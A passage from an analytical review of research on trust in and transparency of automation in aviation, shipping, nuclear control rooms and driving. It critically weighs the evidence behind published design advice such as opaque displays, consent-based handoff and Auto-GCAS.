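| Aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust | Pilots followed an aid more blindly when it included detailed pictures |
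| Show intermediate results of the automation's calculations | The model of how trust forms |
| Simplify the automation's algorithms | The same model; whether a simpler but less capable system would be better remains an open question |
| Allow for culture, gossip and organisation | Research on organisations and personal relationships, with very little on automation |

Even the advice with experiments behind it does not tell a designer how much benefit to expect, or from whom. To be usable, advice has to name the design feature, the users, the task conditions, the measured benefit, the cost and the strength of the evidence. "Show intermediate results" names only the feature. The Australian experiments with uncrewed vehicles allow a fuller version:

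An aid that recommends one of two plans should show the figures behind each plan if the situation is not changing and the user has up to a minute to decide. In a desktop task, students and members of the public who saw the figures accepted 94% of correct recommendations, compared with 88% without them, and decided about four seconds faster. They did not reject more of the wrong recommendations. The evidence comes from one laboratory and does not include professional operators.

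A designer can use these figures to work out when the fuller display is the better choice. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. Accepting six percentage points more of the right ones adds 54 right decisions. With the 90% reliable aid, people rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations using the fuller display and 67% using the other one. If those percentages are accurate, the fuller display adds two wrong acceptances per 1,000 recommendations, so it is better unless accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 27 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But the two-point drop is uncertain. If the true drop were ten points, the threshold would fall to about five times as much harm, and a wrong acceptance in a cockpit could easily exceed that.

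### Three recommendations for Army aviation

Vogl and colleagues offer much broader advice based on their MATB experiment with 24 aviators. They recommend opaque displays by default, and transparent ones only for training, quieter phases of flight or when the pilot asks for them. They also recommend that automation take over a task only with the pilot's consent, except in emergencies. Yet they acknowledge that the sample was small, that trust may develop over longer periods, and that the MATB lacks the complexity, stress and stakes of real missions. They write that applying the findings will require tests in higher-fidelity simulators, in aircraft and eventually in the field.

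The case for opaque displays depends on the claim that the transparent panel raised workload, but the published averages contradict this. The panel's clearest drawback was slightly poorer comprehension, while projection was much better. Vogl and colleagues also advise designers to avoid "persistent confidence readouts", although their panel did not display the automation's confidence level.

The aviator study did not test transparency on demand. Each aviator had the panel throughout two sessions and did not have it in the other two, so nobody could call it up when needed. In the Australian vehicle task, people who could choose how much to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed display. That result is a reason to test on-demand transparency before recommending it, although a busy pilot might gain more from a panel she can close.

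Voluntary handoff has better support. Aviators averaged 69 on the communications task with voluntary handoff and 44 with forced handoff, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, if this score includes periods when the automation was working the radio, some of the gain may come from the automation rather than the aviators. Comprehension was also better with voluntary handoff, but one of the questions favoured aviators who had chosen what to automate.

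The evidence that consent increases trust is weaker. On the questionnaire, aviators rated the system's performance at 4.2 out of 7 with voluntary handoff and 4.0 with forced handoff, which is not a detectable difference. Vogl and colleagues report an effect on trust, but it came mainly from how long aviators looked at automated tasks. Forced handoffs may also have benefits that this experiment did not measure. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants became substantially better at detecting the automation's failures after it handed engine monitoring back to them for ten minutes.

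The table restates each recommendation so that it goes no further than these data, and gives a result that would overturn the restated version.

| Published advice | Advice that the data support | Flight-simulator result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Use opaque displays by default | Do not make either display the default yet. Test a workload panel for its effects on both comprehension and projection. | Crews fly clearly worse, or miss more radio calls and warnings, with one of the displays. |
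| Provide transparency on demand | Treat a panel that pilots can open and close as an option to test. | Pilots seldom open it when it would help, or fly worse while reading it. |
| Hand over tasks by consent, except in emergencies | When pilots have time to answer a prompt, let them decide. Expect them to know better which tasks are automated, and perhaps to handle the radio better. Do not promise more trust. | Under heavy workload, pilots answer too late and do worse than pilots whose automation takes over unasked. |

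Researchers should decide before the test how large a loss in performance would be acceptable. Suppose the Army would accept a loss of up to 5 points on a 100-point flying score in return for the panel's benefits. Suppose also that the difference between a pilot's scores with and without the panel has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 24 pilots, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 points either way. The panel would then be acceptable if the average loss were zero and unacceptable if it were 10 points, but a loss of 3 points would be inconclusive.

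Vogl and colleagues also propose that future automation should monitor pilots' gaze and other signals in real time and adjust its displays and handoffs in response, although this monitoring was too unreliable for their own experiment. Their statistical classifier correctly identified which display an aviator had been using in about 97% of cases, but this does not show that it could recognise an overloaded pilot.

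### Requirements from a task analysis

In shipping, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, derived a display's contents from the job instead of from an experiment. They began with a cognitive task analysis, which breaks a job into the judgements it requires and lists the information that each one needs. They then sorted the information for supervising a collision-avoidance system into three layers:

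- Decision: the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps, its changes of course and speed, and whether it intends to give way.
- Analysis: which ships the system considers a risk, what kind of encounter each one is, and where there is room to manoeuvre.
- Input: every vessel and object the system has detected, and the state of its sensors.

Van de Merwe and colleagues put the decision first because a supervisor probably wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision before learning how it reached its answer. They present this order as plausible but unproven. They also point out that the task analysis does not establish how much information to show or when. Showing all three layers at once might overload the supervisor, and a single item might not explain enough.

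Two navigators, with 5 and 19 years' experience, talked through five traffic situations to check the displays. This can reveal a confusing symbol or a missing item, but it cannot show that a layer improves decisions. The situations also left out bad weather and technical failures, when a supervisor might most need to know the state of the sensors.

A task analysis can justify some requirements without an experiment. A supervisor who cannot see that the ship is about to turn right cannot object, so the display must make the planned manoeuvre available. Testing is needed to decide whether the system's analysis should always stay on the screen, because the fuller displays in the later experiment improved navigators' awareness but also slowed them down.

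A designer learns little from the word "opaque". Even the simplest ship display shows the system's planned actions, which would count as transparency in many experiments, whereas the opaque MATB display had only switches. Designers therefore could not apply a cockpit rule favouring opaque displays to ships without a list of what each display contains.

### What flight tests add

Requiring consent before automation takes control is a poor design rule when the person may be unable to give it. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control without the pilot's consent. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems gave warnings, which are no use to a pilot who has lost consciousness and may not help one who is disoriented.

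Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about why they trusted Auto-GCAS. Avoiding false alarms, or nuisance activations, mattered most to the pilots, by which they meant cases where the system took over before they thought it necessary. The engineers ranked their aims accordingly: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid the collision.

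The engineers used flight tests to find out what pilots would consider a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The resulting threshold was 1.5 seconds before the last point at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier systems had used height instead of time. A fixed margin of 150 metres gives 3 seconds to an aircraft closing on the ground at 50 metres per second, but only 0.75 seconds at 200 metres per second, so the same height can be too cautious in a slow dive and too late in a fast one. A desktop study with students could not have produced the 1.5-second threshold, because the students would not have felt what pilots feel as the ground approaches.

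The pilots also trusted the system because it used the manoeuvre they had learned in training and because they had seen it work. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked pilots in the same case study to plot their trust against the system's capability, before and after gaining experience with it. The 11 who did so tended to trust it too little at first and only slightly too little afterwards. When asked how much automation they would accept, 64% chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels.

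These results limit what Vogl and colleagues can claim about forced handoffs. Pilots can evidently accept automation that takes control without being asked if it does so rarely, late and in a familiar way. The comparison is imperfect because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off beforehand, and the system acts for a few seconds in an emergency instead of passing routine tasks back and forth.

Field research also found influences on trust that a desktop task would be unlikely to include. Some people said that Auto-GCAS did not work, citing crashes of aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system. Pilots who respected the engineers trusted the system before they had tried it. Several described it as useful for their colleagues but mentioned no benefit to themselves, an attitude that Koltai and colleagues think could lead to disuse.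 These interviews give some direct support to Lee and See's advice about gossip and organisations, which they had only extrapolated.

The most instructive disagreement was about transparency. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the ground approaches, and they meet when the system takes over. Lyons and colleagues report that the arrowheads helped pilots anticipate the manoeuvre. But according to Koltai and colleagues, pilots argued over whether the arrowheads should be on by default, because a pilot might use them to judge how low she could safely fly. Three of the 15 pilots thought that having Auto-GCAS would change how people fly, and one said that he was already more comfortable flying lower. A trust questionnaire would not detect this effect, because a pilot might trust the system exactly as much as it deserved and still use the extra safety to take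 more risks.

The field study raised the question of whether the arrowheads cause pilots to fly lower, but its interviews cannot show that they do. Koltai and colleagues suggest a simulator experiment in which some pilots have the arrowheads and others do not, with altitude as one of the measures. Randomly assigning pilots to these groups would help to answer the question.

The field evidence has other weaknesses. These pilots had helped to develop or test the system, which may have biased them in its favour, and they gave their opinions before ordinary squadrons had used it. Lyons and colleagues also describe Auto-GCAS as approaching 98% reliability, but that figure comes from a design aim of preventing up to 98% of past accidents of this kind, and does not measure how often the system would activate needlessly. Flight tests can establish that rate only slowly. After 1,000 flights without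 a nuisance activation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence.

Simulation may provide more evidence about rare events than realistic use does. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes traffic situations that a ship will meet within months from those it might meet once in a century. Computers can run huge numbers of simulated encounters to find the rare ones, and human testers can then examine the doubtful results. The international principle for unconventional ship designs requires them to be at least as safe as conventional ones, but researchers lack a firm baseline for this comparison because it is hard to measure how safely human navigators behave. A software update after approval can also change how a system behaves, so good evidence about one version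 may not apply to the next.

### How official guidance treats its evidence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control room designs, and its staff needed criteria for judging automation. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) summarises how the research team developed these criteria. The team first described automation along six dimensions, including its level, its reliability and how flexibly it shares work with people. They then looked for evidence in existing standards, handbook chapters, research papers and operating experience from nuclear power and other industries. They derived general principles from this evidence and used them to write guidelines for reviewers.

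This procedure lets a reader trace the guidance to a body of research, but the summary does not rate the evidence for each principle. One principle is that operators should have well-calibrated trust and that displays should support it, for example by showing how reliable the automation is in different contexts. O'Hara and colleagues list Lee and See among their sources on trust. Lee and See had called their similar advice tentative, but the principle, which a regulator's staff may apply, omits that caution. Another principle is that people should be able to stop or redirect automation. That may be wise, but a reviewer cannot tell from the summary whether it comes from experiments, accidents or expert opinion.

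The nuclear guidance is more flexible about consent than the advice for Army aviation. O'Hara and colleagues define operation by consent as one of five levels of automation and do not recommend it for every task. They accept that automation must sometimes act without consent, as when it shuts down a reactor, because people cannot always do this reliably in the time available.

In a research letter, the regulator, the NRC, judged its existing guidance on adaptive automation sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor such systems and detect their failures, but not for reviewing the events that trigger a change of control or the different configurations of people and automation. In a companion letter, it reported finding few guidelines anywhere for dividing work between people and adaptive automation. Vogl and colleagues give firm advice on some of the topics where guidance is lacking.

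O'Hara and colleagues found that most human factors standards said little about displays for automation. They named one exception, the US Federal Aviation Administration's Human Factors Design Guide, which added guidance on automation in a 2002 update. The Australian vehicle experiments and the MATB experiment on transparency came years later, so they could not have informed that guidance.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2018). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. The guidance states that researchers had not studied current driving automation extensively, so it draws partly on human factors research from other fields.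 Designers can therefore see that some of the advice rests on evidence from quite different settings.

In a more cautious report from the same research programme, NHTSA described three experiments on how a car should regain a driver's attention or ask her to take over. The most effective methods included a non-visual signal. The report presents these results only as evidence that could support future design principles.

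NHTSA's voluntary guidance for more highly automated cars lists the human-machine interface among 12 priority elements of safety design, in what the agency calls a nonregulatory approach. HFES (2022), the US-based society for human factors specialists, went further in a policy statement, calling for minimum interface standards that include transparency. It also asked for assessments that rate the risk of each human factors issue and describe the research done to reduce it. A reviewer could then see whether a serious risk had only a small desktop study behind it, though the assessments would not grade the evidence directly.

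### Advising early or waiting

The argument for early advice is that companies will build and sell systems whether or not researchers have finished. *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021) gives such advice for Level 2 cars, whose drivers can become disengaged from driving. Its recommendations are based on the "best currently available methods" for keeping drivers engaged and telling them where they can safely use the system. Without such advice, each manufacturer would rely on its own judgement, which may have less evidence behind it. Early advice can also lead to the realistic tests it lacks, because a company that adopts it can report what happens.

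Those who would rather wait can reply that advice is hard to withdraw once companies have built it into equipment and training. The advice may also get the direction of an effect wrong, not just its size, as the averages in the MATB experiment suggest for opaque displays. Advice that gives precise numbers is especially risky. In studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed in 2017, drivers took from 1 to 15 seconds to respond to a request to take over, perhaps partly because experimenters chose different participants and gave different instructions. A rule that based the warning time on just one of those studies could give many drivers too little time to respond.

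Which side is right depends on how much harm a wrong rule would do. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of being right, and realistic tests would take three years. If it prevents ten errors a year when right and causes ten when wrong, adopting it now prevents 12 errors on average before the tests finish. If it causes 30 errors a year when wrong, adopting it now adds six on average. Advice that is easy to reverse, such as adding a layer that operators can switch off, can therefore be issued on weaker evidence than advice that removes information or takes away control.

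By this standard, the Army could reasonably try consent prompts now in simulators and training flights, where an instructor can step in if a pilot answers too late. It should wait before removing an informative panel from operational cockpits, because pilots may be using the panel in ways that did not show up in a ten-minute session.
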